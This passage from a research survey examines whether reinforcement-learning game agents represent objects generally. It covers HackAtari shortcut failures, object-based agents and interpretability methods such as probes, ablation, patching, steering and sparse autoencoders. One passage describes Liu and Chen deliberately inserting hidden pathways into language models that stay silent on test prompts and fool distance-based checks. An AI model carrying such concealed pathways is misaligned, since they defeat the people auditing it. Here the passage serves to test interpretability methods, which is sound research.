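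The main comparison covered 17 games and 32 variations. It included PPO, four methods that learn to predict the return from each action (DQN, C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), and IMPALA, which learns a policy and a critic from many copies of the game running in parallel. C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games. Every agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, about 39 days of play at normal speed. Each then played 30 episodes of the original and of each variation, with no further training.

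The researchers also recruited 128 people online, none of them professional players, though the paper elsewhere gives the number as 134 or 160. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original version and one variation for 15 minutes each, in that order.

To compare games with different scoring systems, the study subtracts the score of an agent that acts at random:

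$$\text{change}=\frac{(M_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{new}})-(M_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}}|}$$

$M$ is the player's score and $R$ is the random agent's score, on the original game (old) or the variation (new). In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 on both versions. The PPO agent's lead over random play fell from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85%. People's average score rose from −15.2 to −12.2, so their lead grew from 5.4 to 8.4, a change of about +55%.

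These are some of the scores that Blüml and colleagues report, with the original game before each arrow and the variation after it:

| Game | What changes | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes line up and stand still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
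| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more sharply on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze changes. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players were tired or had learned safe routes that didn't work in the new maze. If the second explanation is right, people also picked up a heuristic tied to one layout.

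The agents, by contrast, did much worse on most of the variations, including some tiny ones. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels, which a person might not notice, cut the DQN agent's score from 4,173 to 475. There were exceptions. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stayed still, DQN's score roughly quadrupled, although PPO's fell by about 85%.

IMPALA is the most important exception, because its average across the variations was still above human level. This average uses a scale on which random play is 0% and a professional game tester's score on the original game is 100%, and it leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. But IMPALA's performance was very uneven. In Space Invaders with the shields moved three pixels, it scored about five times as much as the professional had on the original game. It scored 0 on the variations of Kangaroo, Frostbite and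 Bank Heist, and it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people also played.

Still, IMPALA's performance barely dropped in Pong, and it coped with the stopped cars in Freeway, so pixel-trained agents don't inevitably learn the shortcuts that the others did. Blüml and colleagues credit its architecture in one passage and its training method in another. The comparison can't show which helped, because IMPALA differed from most of the other agents in both.

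The comparison with people also doesn't show that people and agents differ only in what they represent. In the altered Pong, people's average of −12.2 was only slightly better than PPO's −15 and well below IMPALA's 6. People improved from a weak starting point, after very little time to develop habits. They also always played the variation last, so practice and fatigue both affected the result. Still, the variations were mostly no harder for people, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the agents' failures.

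### Agents that receive objects as input

Blüml and colleagues tested whether agents fail only because they can't pick out objects from pixels. They used several object-based agents, all trained with PPO. Some received images in which everything except the objects was blank, while others received a list of each object's type, position and other properties.

An agent that sees each object as a plain white box can cope much better when only the colours change. In Boxing, turning the player red cut the ordinary PPO agent's score from 99 to −1, while the agent with boxes scored 96 before and after. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the agent with boxes had trained for only 40 million frames, but it suggests that the ordinary agent relied on the player's appearance to detect it.

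The same inputs helped much less when the game's behaviour changed. In Freeway, the agent with boxes scored 33 on the original game and 0 when all the cars stopped. It received the positions of the chicken and the cars, so poor object detection probably doesn't explain the drop. The agent had probably learned to time its moves using patterns in the traffic, which disappeared when the cars stopped.

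The most robust object-based agents were SCoBots, which Delfosse and colleagues introduced. A SCoBot takes a list of objects, calculates relations between them, such as the distance from the paddle to the ball, and chooses an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can read. Across all the variations in the HackAtari study, SCoBots' human-normalised score fell by about 20%, the smallest drop of any agent. In the human comparison, their scores fell by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Object inputs are therefore an advantage, but SCoBots also have a simpler decision rule, and even they failed on some variations.

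*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) compared six forms of input on Pong. Every agent won the original game 21–0, which makes their differences on the altered versions more informative.

| What the agent receives | Opponent stands still | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grey image | −4.4 | not reported |
| Objects with their appearance, background removed | 20.0 | 21.0 |
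| A plain white box for each object | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| A box shaded by object type | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| A separate grid for each object type | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| A list of exact object properties | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The agent with the most precise information about the objects, including the ball's exact position, did worst and lost every point when the opponent stood still. Its input listed the ball's height and the opponent's height as two numbers, with nothing to mark the ball as the object about to hit the agent's paddle. Convolutional networks process nearby parts of an image together, which may have made it easier for the agents that received images to use the ball's position. Blüml and colleagues propose this explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it in isolation. They also found that the advantage of image input didn't extend consistently to other games.

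### Real detectors and context-triggered rules

These results suggest that agents may combine general representations with heuristics. An agent may have detectors for keys, balls or enemies that work in many layouts, but respond to what it detects using context-dependent rules that happened to work in training.

A simple model makes the idea precise. Let $x_i$ be the location that the detector for entity $i$ reports, and let $m(a,x_i)$ be 1 if action $a$ moves the agent towards that location and 0 otherwise. The agent's preference for each action is

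$$\text{preference}(a)=\sum_i g_i(s)\,m(a,x_i)$$

Here $g_i(s)$ is the weight that the agent gives to entity $i$ in situation $s$. If the agent gives a weight of 1 to a key on its left and 0.4 to a chest on its right, it goes left. If it already holds enough keys for every remaining chest, the weight on the key should be 0. That situation never arose in training in Keys and Chests, so an agent could keep the weight at 1 without losing reward.

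This model explains how agents can navigate competently to the wrong target. Good detectors and navigation let the agent reach a key in a new maze, but a bad weight sends it to a key it doesn't need. The maze agent fits this pattern, since it has cheese channels but sometimes heads for the top-right corner. So does the Heist agent, which fetches the blue key when no locks remain.

The heuristics account also predicts that changes to appearance and changes to the game should cause different kinds of failure. A new colour can stop a detector from working, while a change in the game's behaviour can make a rule choose the wrong action even when the detector still works. Results from object-based agents fit this prediction, since better input largely fixed the problems with colour but left many of the problems with gameplay.

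The weakness of the intermediate view is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. If an agent walks past a key, researchers can attribute the error to the detector, and if it fetches a useless key, to the weight. They can test the view only if they can find the detectors and triggers inside the network and change them separately. The view also leaves open how general the detectors are, since a key detector might work only against certain backgrounds or near certain objects.

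### What a fall in score leaves open

In the HackAtari study, Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning agents consistently rely on shortcuts, and argue that long training and large networks don't guarantee coherent representations of a task. Their results support the claim about shortcuts well in Pong, where the altered game separates two specific cues. A lower score is much weaker evidence that an agent lacks a coherent representation of the task.

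The Pong agent with the object list is the clearest counterexample. Its input contained an exact, reliable code for the ball, so its failure had to come from what the network did with that code. SCoBots can also learn to copy the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues corrected this by removing the opponent's paddle from the distance calculations, without improving how the system detected the ball. The corrected agent received the ball's position in the same form as before, but now had to use it.

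An agent can also score low because of what it was rewarded for in training. In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo and earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and climbing to her child. The PPO agent scored 13,525 on the original game, over four times the professional's 3,035, and Blüml and colleagues observe that agents put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the child. The variation removes the monkeys, which were the agent's main source of points. The agent scored 0 on it, so it hadn't learned to make the climb when there was nothing to punch. But punching had earned it many points in the original game, so the failure is partly due to a fault in the reward and is weak evidence about whether the agent could represent the child.

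Retraining can show that a network is able to learn the right cue. When Shah and colleagues repeated the coin experiment with coins scattered over the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. An inability to learn the task therefore doesn't explain why the original agent ran past the coin. But the retrained agent has different weights, so its success doesn't reveal whether the original agent represented the coin and ignored it or never represented it.

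Even a correct guess about an agent's goal can miss part of what it learned. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from the coin game, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference, but the predictions were much higher near the end of the level, which suggested that the agent valued reaching the end wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, so watching the agent's movements alone would have revealed only the policy's heuristic.

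The cause of a failure is less certain for an agent trained on pixels than for one that receives a list. If the agent misses the ball in the altered Pong, its network may never have encoded the ball's height, may have encoded it in an early layer and discarded it later, or may have kept it but given more weight to the opponent's paddle.

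## How to show what an agent's network encodes

To find out why an agent misses the ball in the altered Pong, researchers can try to decode the ball's height from the activations at each layer, then change the activations and watch what the agent does. Decoding the height successfully is evidence that the layer encodes it, but only a change in behaviour shows that the network uses it. To learn whether the same encoding covers an unfamiliar entity, researchers must test the agent with that entity.

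### Probes

To build a probe, a researcher trains a classifier to predict a property, such as the column of the blue key, from the activations of a network whose own weights stay fixed. Let $h$ be the list of activations in one layer for one input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, write a linear probe as

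$$\hat y=g(Wh+b)$$

The probe learns the numbers in $W$ and $b$. If the grid has five columns, $Wh+b$ is a list of five scores, and $g$ is the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The researcher runs the agent through many layouts, records the activations and the correct column $y$ each time, and adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the average error

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \hat y^{(i)}_{y^{(i)}}$$

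Here $\hat y^{(i)}_{y^{(i)}}$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct column in example $i$. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and 0.1 adds 2.3. The accuracy that matters is on examples outside the fitting set. Neighbouring frames of an episode are nearly identical, so the researcher has to hold out whole episodes rather than single frames.

Suppose that, on 1,000 test images, a linear probe on a middle layer of the three-key agent predicts the next key with 97% accuracy. This is weak evidence that the layer encodes the current target, because the panel beside the grid displays the answer and a linear probe on the raw image gets 96%. If the two probes' errors were independent, that gap would be about 1.2 standard errors, so chance could easily produce it. The layer may simply be passing on the part of the image that shows the panel.

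The probe on the raw image is one baseline. Another is a probe on the same network with its random starting weights, which is useful because even random layers preserve much of the image. Baselines are most informative for properties that are hard to read from pixels, such as the first move of the shortest route around walls. If a probe predicted that move with 90% accuracy from the trained network, 45% from the raw image and 50% from the untrained network, training would clearly have made the move easier to read.

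A network may still use a property when a probe for it only matches its baseline. The agent could copy the panel colour through every layer and depend on it completely, and the two probes would still score the same. This matters in games with informative displays, such as the game in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, where baseline probes for the agent's possible goals also scored highly.

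High accuracy can also come from the probe itself, which may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with probes that predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In their control task, every distinct word gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it appears. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

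| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy was higher on the first layer because word identity was easier to read there.

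A probe trained on a key-collecting agent may detect only the stage of the episode. If the agent always takes blue, then green, then red, a probe can predict the next key from the number remaining. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where the position of a state predicts how often the model goes on to succeed. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 cases at the layers the paper concentrates on.

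The equivalent for keys is to shuffle labels among frames with the same number of keys left. If the key order never varies, all those frames have the same label, so shuffling changes nothing and selectivity is zero. Zero selectivity here means that even an accurate probe on this data can't show whether the network encodes the target or only the number of keys left.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give each word a single tag, although a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, so pure memorisation is the best strategy and the task is a poor match for real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes ran on a randomly initialised network. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe, so selectivity doesn't cleanly measure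 the probe's contribution. It's best reported alongside the two baselines.

The network may encode the property in a form that a linear probe can't detect, so low accuracy doesn't prove that the property is absent. A larger probe might detect it, but with lower selectivity.

Probes can also give a first indication of whether a network encodes different entities in the same way. A researcher can train a probe to predict the current target's position on frames where the target is blue, then test it on frames where the target is red. Johnston and Fusi tested their readouts in the same way. A probe that only detects blue pixels would not be expected to locate a red target, so success in this test is harder to attribute to the raw image.

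None of these probes shows that later layers use what the probe reads. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) states that a probe establishes that a property is present, but a causal claim requires that the network use it.

### Ablation

Ablation replaces some activations with values that lack the information of interest, and the researcher compares the agent's behaviour before and after. If the agent can no longer find the blue key after the researcher ablates a channel, that channel seems to matter for finding it.

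The choice of replacement changes what the experiment tests. Suppose a channel is 5 on the blue key's square of the 5 by 5 grid and 0 on the other 24. Setting the whole channel to zero gives the same map as a level without a blue key, which the agent encounters whenever it has collected the key. But for a channel that normally rests at 3, a grid of zeros might never occur. Replacing the key channel with its average over all layouts gives a weak signal of 0.2 on every square, which no single layout produces. Taking the channel from a randomly chosen layout gives a normal map, usually with the key in the wrong place.

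*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zero is an arbitrary replacement value, and that replacing activations with zeros or random noise can push a network far from its normal activations. Averages and values from other inputs usually stay closer. These replacements also remove only the information that varies between inputs, so a constant signal such as "this is a key level" survives. When the replacement values come from other inputs, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) recommends averaging the effects of many substitutions, because a single substituted value may happen to encode a position near the key's true one.

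It is tempting to combine a probe with an ablation. The researcher takes the direction $\hat w$ that the probe found, scaled to length 1, and removes it from the activations:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found that this ablation did not remove the information. It tested networks trained on tasks such as tracking the nesting depth of brackets or determining whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones. In one network trained on the bracket task, a probe read the depth perfectly before the ablation, and a newly fitted probe did so afterwards. In a network trained on the digits task, probe accuracy was 0.987 before and 0.988 after.

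For example, a network may have two activations that hold the same value $y$, so that $h=(y,y)$. A probe may learn to read only the first. Removing that activation leaves $(0,y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second. The agent's behaviour collapses if later layers use the first activation and doesn't change if they use the second, so neither outcome shows whether the agent needs $y$.

A better test removes one direction after another until no linear probe beats chance, then compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. On this test, Jiang's two pretrained networks lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy in relative terms, compared with less than 3% for random directions. Removing only a single direction had made some of the same representations look irrelevant. In the pretrained networks, removal did the most damage at a different layer from the one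 where the probe was most accurate. The test covers only information that a linear probe can read, and later layers may compensate for what is missing, which *The Hydra Effect* calls self-repair. Finding no effect is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information.

### Resampling

Ablation shows that something broke. Resampling makes a more specific prediction about what the agent will do. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure: run the network on one input and save some activations, then run it on another input and overwrite the corresponding activations with the saved ones. Calling the saved activations $h_{\text{donor}}$ and the others $h_{\text{original}}$, the result is

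$$h_{\text{new}}=P\,h_{\text{donor}}+(I-P)\,h_{\text{original}}$$

$P$ picks out the part to replace, which might be a few channels or a few directions in the activation space, and $I-P$ keeps the rest.

Suppose a researcher believes that certain channels tell the agent where the blue key is, and affect its behaviour only in that way. This leads to two predictions:

- Swapping in those channels from a layout with the blue key in the same place should change nothing, even if everything else in the layout is different.
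- Swapping them in from a layout with the blue key in another place should send the agent to that other place.

If the agent is in the centre of the grid and the blue key is at the left edge, the agent should still go left when we replace its network's activations with those from any layout that has the key on the same square. If the activations come from a layout with the key at the right edge, the agent should go right, even though the image still shows the key on the left.

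Both tests are needed because channels can easily pass either one without encoding the key's position. Channels that do nothing would pass the same-position test, and channels that merely break the agent when disturbed would pass the different-position test. If channels pass both, that is much harder to explain unless they encode the key's position. When Mini and colleagues ran both tests on the cheese channels, swaps from a different cheese position changed the agent's preferred move far more often than swaps from the same position, though same-position swaps sometimes changed it too.

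Counting changes in behaviour is a lenient way to score the second prediction, because the agent may change course and go somewhere irrelevant. A stricter score is interchange intervention accuracy, which Muratore and Mathis describe as the share of swaps after which the network's output is the one the hypothesis predicts:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\left[a_i^{\text{after swap}}=a_i^{\text{predicted}}\right]$$

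The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the actions match and 0 otherwise. With four directions, an agent that moves at random after the swap would score 25%. In some pairs of layouts, both keys lie in the same direction, so the predicted move is the same with or without a swap. If 50 of 200 pairs are like this, channels with no effect also score 25%. The researcher should leave those pairs out.

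*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and ways of corrupting the input could lead to different interpretations. For example, a researcher who records only the agent's preferred move would count a swap that lowers the probability of "left" from 0.51 to 0.49 and raises "right" from 0.49 to 0.51, although the agent has barely changed. The same researcher would miss a swap that lowers "left" from 0.99 to 0.60, which is a large effect. Reporting probabilities as well as preferred moves avoids both problems.

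The direction of the swap also affects what it tests. In *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score text, copying a component from a worse case into a better one tests whether the component is necessary, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient. In Pong, a researcher could copy activations from a point where the agent returns the ball into one where it misses because the opponent's paddle is frozen. If the agent then moves to the right height, those activations are sufficient to correct the error.

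Resampling cannot separate cues that always coincide in the chosen layouts. The blue key is also the brightest on the three-key grid, so a swap that redirects the agent might have changed where the network represents the blue key or where it represents the brightest key. The researcher needs a donor layout with a dim blue key on one side and a bright green key on the other, so that the agent would move differently under each hypothesis.

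### Steering and clamping

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations, and clamping sets an activation to a fixed value whatever the input. Barez and colleagues write steering as

$$\tilde h=h+\alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector $v$ can be the weights of a probe or the difference between average activations in two situations. For a key agent, it might be the average over frames where the agent heads for the green key minus the average over frames where it heads for the blue one.

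Both methods have shown that activations can control an agent's behaviour. Mini and colleagues could often redirect the maze agent by clamping one activation to a high value, and the Heist agent in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* changed targets when the experimenter added the same number to every activation in a layer. These results are weaker evidence about how the agent normally chooses, because the researcher picked the value, often after trying many.

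The main concern is that clamping can set a value outside its normal range. Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs $\max(0,z-3)$, and $z$ never exceeds 2 in any real game, so the unit always outputs 0. If a researcher clamps $z$ to 5.5, the unit outputs 2.5 and may push the agent towards the chosen square. Even if the clamp moves the agent, the researcher would be wrong to conclude that $z$ normally guides it.

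Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call this kind of departure from normal activations pernicious. For most claims about behaviour, a departure is harmless if later layers don't respond to it. They also prove that resampling doesn't guarantee normal activations, even though every value comes from a real input. For example, suppose normal activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin. The points $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc, at a distance of $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre. The same can happen in a maze if a swap places the cheese where the current maze has a wall.

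One safeguard is to compare the size of the disturbance with the normal variation in activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for steering, resampling and added noise in a language model. The altered activations stayed within the normal range, and similar disturbances at the next position in the text affected the model's stated confidence very differently. A general disruption of the network would probably have had similar effects at both positions.

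An intervention can keep activations close to normal and still produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) inserted hidden pathways into four language models. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions could activate them. Among interventions that produced the expected answer, Liu and Chen tested whether distance from normal activations could identify those that had worked through a hidden pathway. On a task about "he" and "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance, because the interventions that used a hidden pathway were, if anything, closer to normal.

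Liu and Chen's alternative restricts each unit in the later layers to the values it takes in normal runs with the same output, then measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. This worked well when individual units in the hidden pathway left their normal range, but was much less reliable when each unit stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal.

The problem may be uncommon in networks that haven't been deliberately altered. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In an unmodified Qwen model, the share was about 30% for one demanding type of intervention, which the researchers had optimised while preventing it from using the genuine signal. These figures come from language models and don't carry over directly to game-playing agents, but they suggest preferring interventions that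 take little searching to find and use values that occur in play. In the Heist agent, clamping regions to zero used values that occur in play, while most successful changes to single channels needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far require the researcher to name a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for recurring patterns in the activations. It is a second network that rewrites each list of activations $h$ as a combination of a few features from a large set:

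$$f=\max(0,\,W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature, and the corresponding column of $W_d$ is that feature's pattern of activations. The first term of the loss $L$ penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features or strong ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Suppose a blue key always raises two channels by 1 each, and every column of $W_d$ has length 1. Using one feature for each channel adds $2\lambda$ to the loss. Using a single feature that points along both channels adds only $\sqrt2\,\lambda\approx1.41\lambda$ and reconstructs the activations equally well. The loss is therefore lower with a single feature for the blue key, even if neither channel is specific to it.

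A sparse autoencoder is useful when a channel responds to several entities. The channel may mix separate codes, which the autoencoder may split into one feature for each entity. If it doesn't, the entities may share a code. In the Heist agent, individual features still responded to several entities at different strengths. According to the thesis summary, this confirms that the network doesn't use a separate channel for each entity.

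If a blue key gives a channel the value 2 and a red key gives it 4, one sparse autoencoder feature can reconstruct both, at strengths 2 and 4. Separate features pointing in the same direction would give the same loss, so training doesn't favour splitting them. A single feature is consistent with a shared code in which strength marks identity, but it doesn't show that the network treats the two keys alike. A split isn't conclusive either, because it also depends on the number of features and the value of $\lambda$. Barez and colleagues list unwanted splitting and instability between training runs among the known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders.

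A feature can also correlate with an outcome without helping to cause it. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, show this with GPT-2 small, an old language model. They gave it 300 sentences in which one person hands an object to another and the correct next word is the recipient's name. The model was right 79.7% of the time.

Of 24,576 features, feature 17,491 best separated failures from successes. On average, it was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes, a difference of 2.93 standard deviations. An automatic label described it as a feature for cryptographic keys. It was active almost only in sentences whose object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences, compared with 19 of the other 255. The obvious explanation was that the model confused door keys with encryption keys and lost track of the people.

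The researchers then removed the feature's contribution from the activations. Accuracy on the 45 sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. It should have risen if the feature had caused the failures. A classifier trained on the raw activations also predicted failure as well as one trained on the best 100 features. Both scored about 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers generated new sentences with different random seeds, the trouble with "the keys" persisted, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one of five runs.

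The word "keys" probably activated the feature and separately caused the errors. However, as Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge, removing one feature at one layer can't rule out a cause that is spread over several features or located in an earlier layer. Similarly, a feature that is active whenever an agent takes the wrong key may only be detecting that the level contains many keys.

### From activations to weights

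A finding about activations on some inputs may not hold for others. Two units that compute $x$ and $\max(0,x)$ have identical activations whenever $x$ is positive, but at $x=-2$ one gives −2 and the other gives 0. Liu and Chen used this kind of difference to hide pathways deliberately. They set each added unit's threshold above the highest value that any test prompt produced, so no study of activations on those prompts could have revealed the pathways. Likewise, a channel that tracks the key in 200 mazes may do something else in a maze with two keys.

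Direct weight analysis can support claims that hold for every input, at least in the last layer, where the action scores are weighted sums of activations. If a unit has a weight of 2 to "left" and −1 to "right", raising its activation by 1 widens the gap between the two scores by 3. This multiplies the odds of going left instead of right by $e^3\approx20$, whatever the image. But the researcher still has to look at the unit's activations to know that it stands for "key on the left". EleutherAI, a research group, studied a simple PPO agent that chops trees in a block-building game by first examining the weights alone and then checking how the network responded to real data. A weight's effect is much harder to calculate in deeper networks, where many layers separate it from the action.

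Weight grafting tests which weights are enough to produce a behaviour. The researcher copies the agent, trains the copy on a new reward such as "collect only red keys", and transfers some of the changed weights back:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}}=\theta+m\odot(\theta'-\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the extra training, and $m$ contains a 1 for each weight to transfer and a 0 for the others. $\odot$ multiplies each entry of $m$ by the corresponding difference in weights. If transferring a small set of weights makes the original agent behave like the retrained one, that set is sufficient for the change in behaviour, as happened with the agent in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*.

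The extra training may have built the behaviour or strengthened a simple reflex, an explanation described as plausible in the write-up itself. The result therefore doesn't show that the original weights held a goal that the graft redirected. Grafting the same number of weights from an agent trained on an unrelated reward would show whether the effect is specific. Undoing the selected changes in the retrained agent would show whether the new behaviour depends on them. Even with these tests, the result would locate a behaviour without showing how the network represents the entities involved.

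### Behavioural tests

Internal measurements cannot replace tests in situations that break the regularities of training. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. An agent walks along a T-shaped corridor to a reward at the left or right end. One agent trained only in mazes where the floor type, grass or sand, always indicated which side the reward was on. Another trained on all four combinations of floor type and reward side.

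In mazes where the floor matched the side as in training, both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the reward was on the left. The researchers then moved the reward independently of the floor and calculated

$$P(\text{goes left}\mid \text{reward set to left})=\sum_{f}P(\text{goes left}\mid f,\text{reward left})\,P(f)$$

This average weights each floor type $f$ by its overall frequency, so the floor no longer predicts the reward. The result was still 0.996 for the agent trained on every combination, but only 0.536 for the other, close to the 0.5 expected of an agent that looks only at the floor. Moving the reward showed that the second agent wasn't following the reward. To find out what it was following, the researchers had to guess the cue and change the floor as well.

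For a multi-entity task, four kinds of change are especially informative. New positions test whether the agent memorised levels, but they have to include places where the entity never appeared in training, such as outside the top-right corner for the cheese. New orders test whether the agent learned a fixed sequence, as in the green-blue-red panel on the three-key grid. New counts test whether the agent adjusts to how many entities it needs, as in Keys and Chests, and removing entities can be as informative as adding them. New kinds of entity, such as a purple key, test whether the network's encoding extends beyond the training set.

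A new kind of entity always resembles old ones in some respects. If the agent collects a purple key, it may have recognised a key, or it may approach anything bright and small. The test therefore needs a control object with the same colour and size but no use. The researcher should also check that the agent can still move well in the new level, to avoid mistaking a general breakdown for a failure to recognise the key.

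The number of test levels also limits the conclusion. An agent that succeeds in 100 out of 100 independent levels could still fail in up to about 3% of levels, at 95% confidence. A heuristic that fails only in rare arrangements can easily pass such a test.

Behavioural tests are most useful together with internal ones. If an agent walks past the purple key, a researcher can take a position probe trained on the other keys and apply it without refitting. If the probe locates the purple key, the network encodes it the same way as the other keys, and the fault probably lies in how later layers use that information. If the probe fails, the network probably doesn't encode purple keys the same way, although it may encode them differently.

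A general entity representation has to satisfy all four claims in this table, and each row assumes the evidence in the rows above it.

| Claim about an entity's position | Minimum evidence | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The network encodes it in a form that training made easier to read | A simple probe works on unseen layouts and clearly beats the same probe on raw observations, on an untrained network and on a control task | High probe accuracy alone |
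| The network uses it to choose actions | Swaps from inputs with the same position rarely change behaviour, swaps from a different position send the agent there, and swaps of the same number of other channels do not | A drop in score after ablation, or steering that works only with values outside the normal range |
| Different entities share the code | A probe fitted on one entity works on another without refitting, and activations from a run with one entity redirect an agent that is pursuing another | One channel or feature that is active for several entities |
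| The code extends to new entities | The agent handles kinds and numbers of entity absent from training, with shortcut cues controlled, and the same probe and swaps work on them unchanged | Success in new layouts with familiar entities |

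## One target and several: the Maze and Heist agents

Researchers have applied most of these methods to two agents that learned to navigate mazes from pixels. One looks for a piece of cheese, and the other has to collect up to three keys before it can reach a gem. Both networks contain information about where their targets are, but both agents sometimes use it to follow a rule that worked in training and doesn't suit the new maze. It is less clear how training with up to four targets instead of one changed what the network learned.

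### Eleven maps of the cheese

In 2023, Mini and colleagues studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues placed it anywhere in the maze and looked at pictures of the activations about halfway through the network. They found that 11 of the 128 channels had high values near the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the high values move when the cheese moves.

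The maps work in parts of the maze where the agent never encountered cheese in training. The network doesn't have to learn this kind of generality, because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position. A detector that learned to respond to cheese in the corner will respond to it elsewhere too, apart from effects near the edges of the image.

Mini and colleagues tested whether the agent uses the maps by replacing the eleven channels' activations in 200 mazes with activations from other mazes. They recorded the most probable action at the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate. That action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If each maze supplied one independent trial of each kind, the gap would be about seven standard errors, so chance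 is a poor explanation.

The 40%, however, measures how often the action changed, not how often the new action was correct. Many cheese positions require the same move at the decision square. If half of the replacement positions required the same move as the original, a perfect map could change the action in at most 50% of cases, and 40% would be close to the limit. If only a tenth did, the limit would be 90% and 40% would be mediocre. Counting how often the agent made the correct move for the new position would give the success rate. The 11% means that the channels also affect behaviour through something besides the cheese's position, which may be information about the walls.

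### Redirecting the agent with one number

Mini and colleagues then set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 without editing the other 32,767. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The game has 25 by 25 squares, so each cell of the channel covers about one and a half squares in each direction, and the edit corresponds to a small region.

They measured the effect with a normalised path probability. If a direct route to a square has $n$ steps, and the agent takes the correct step $i$ with probability $p_i$, the score is

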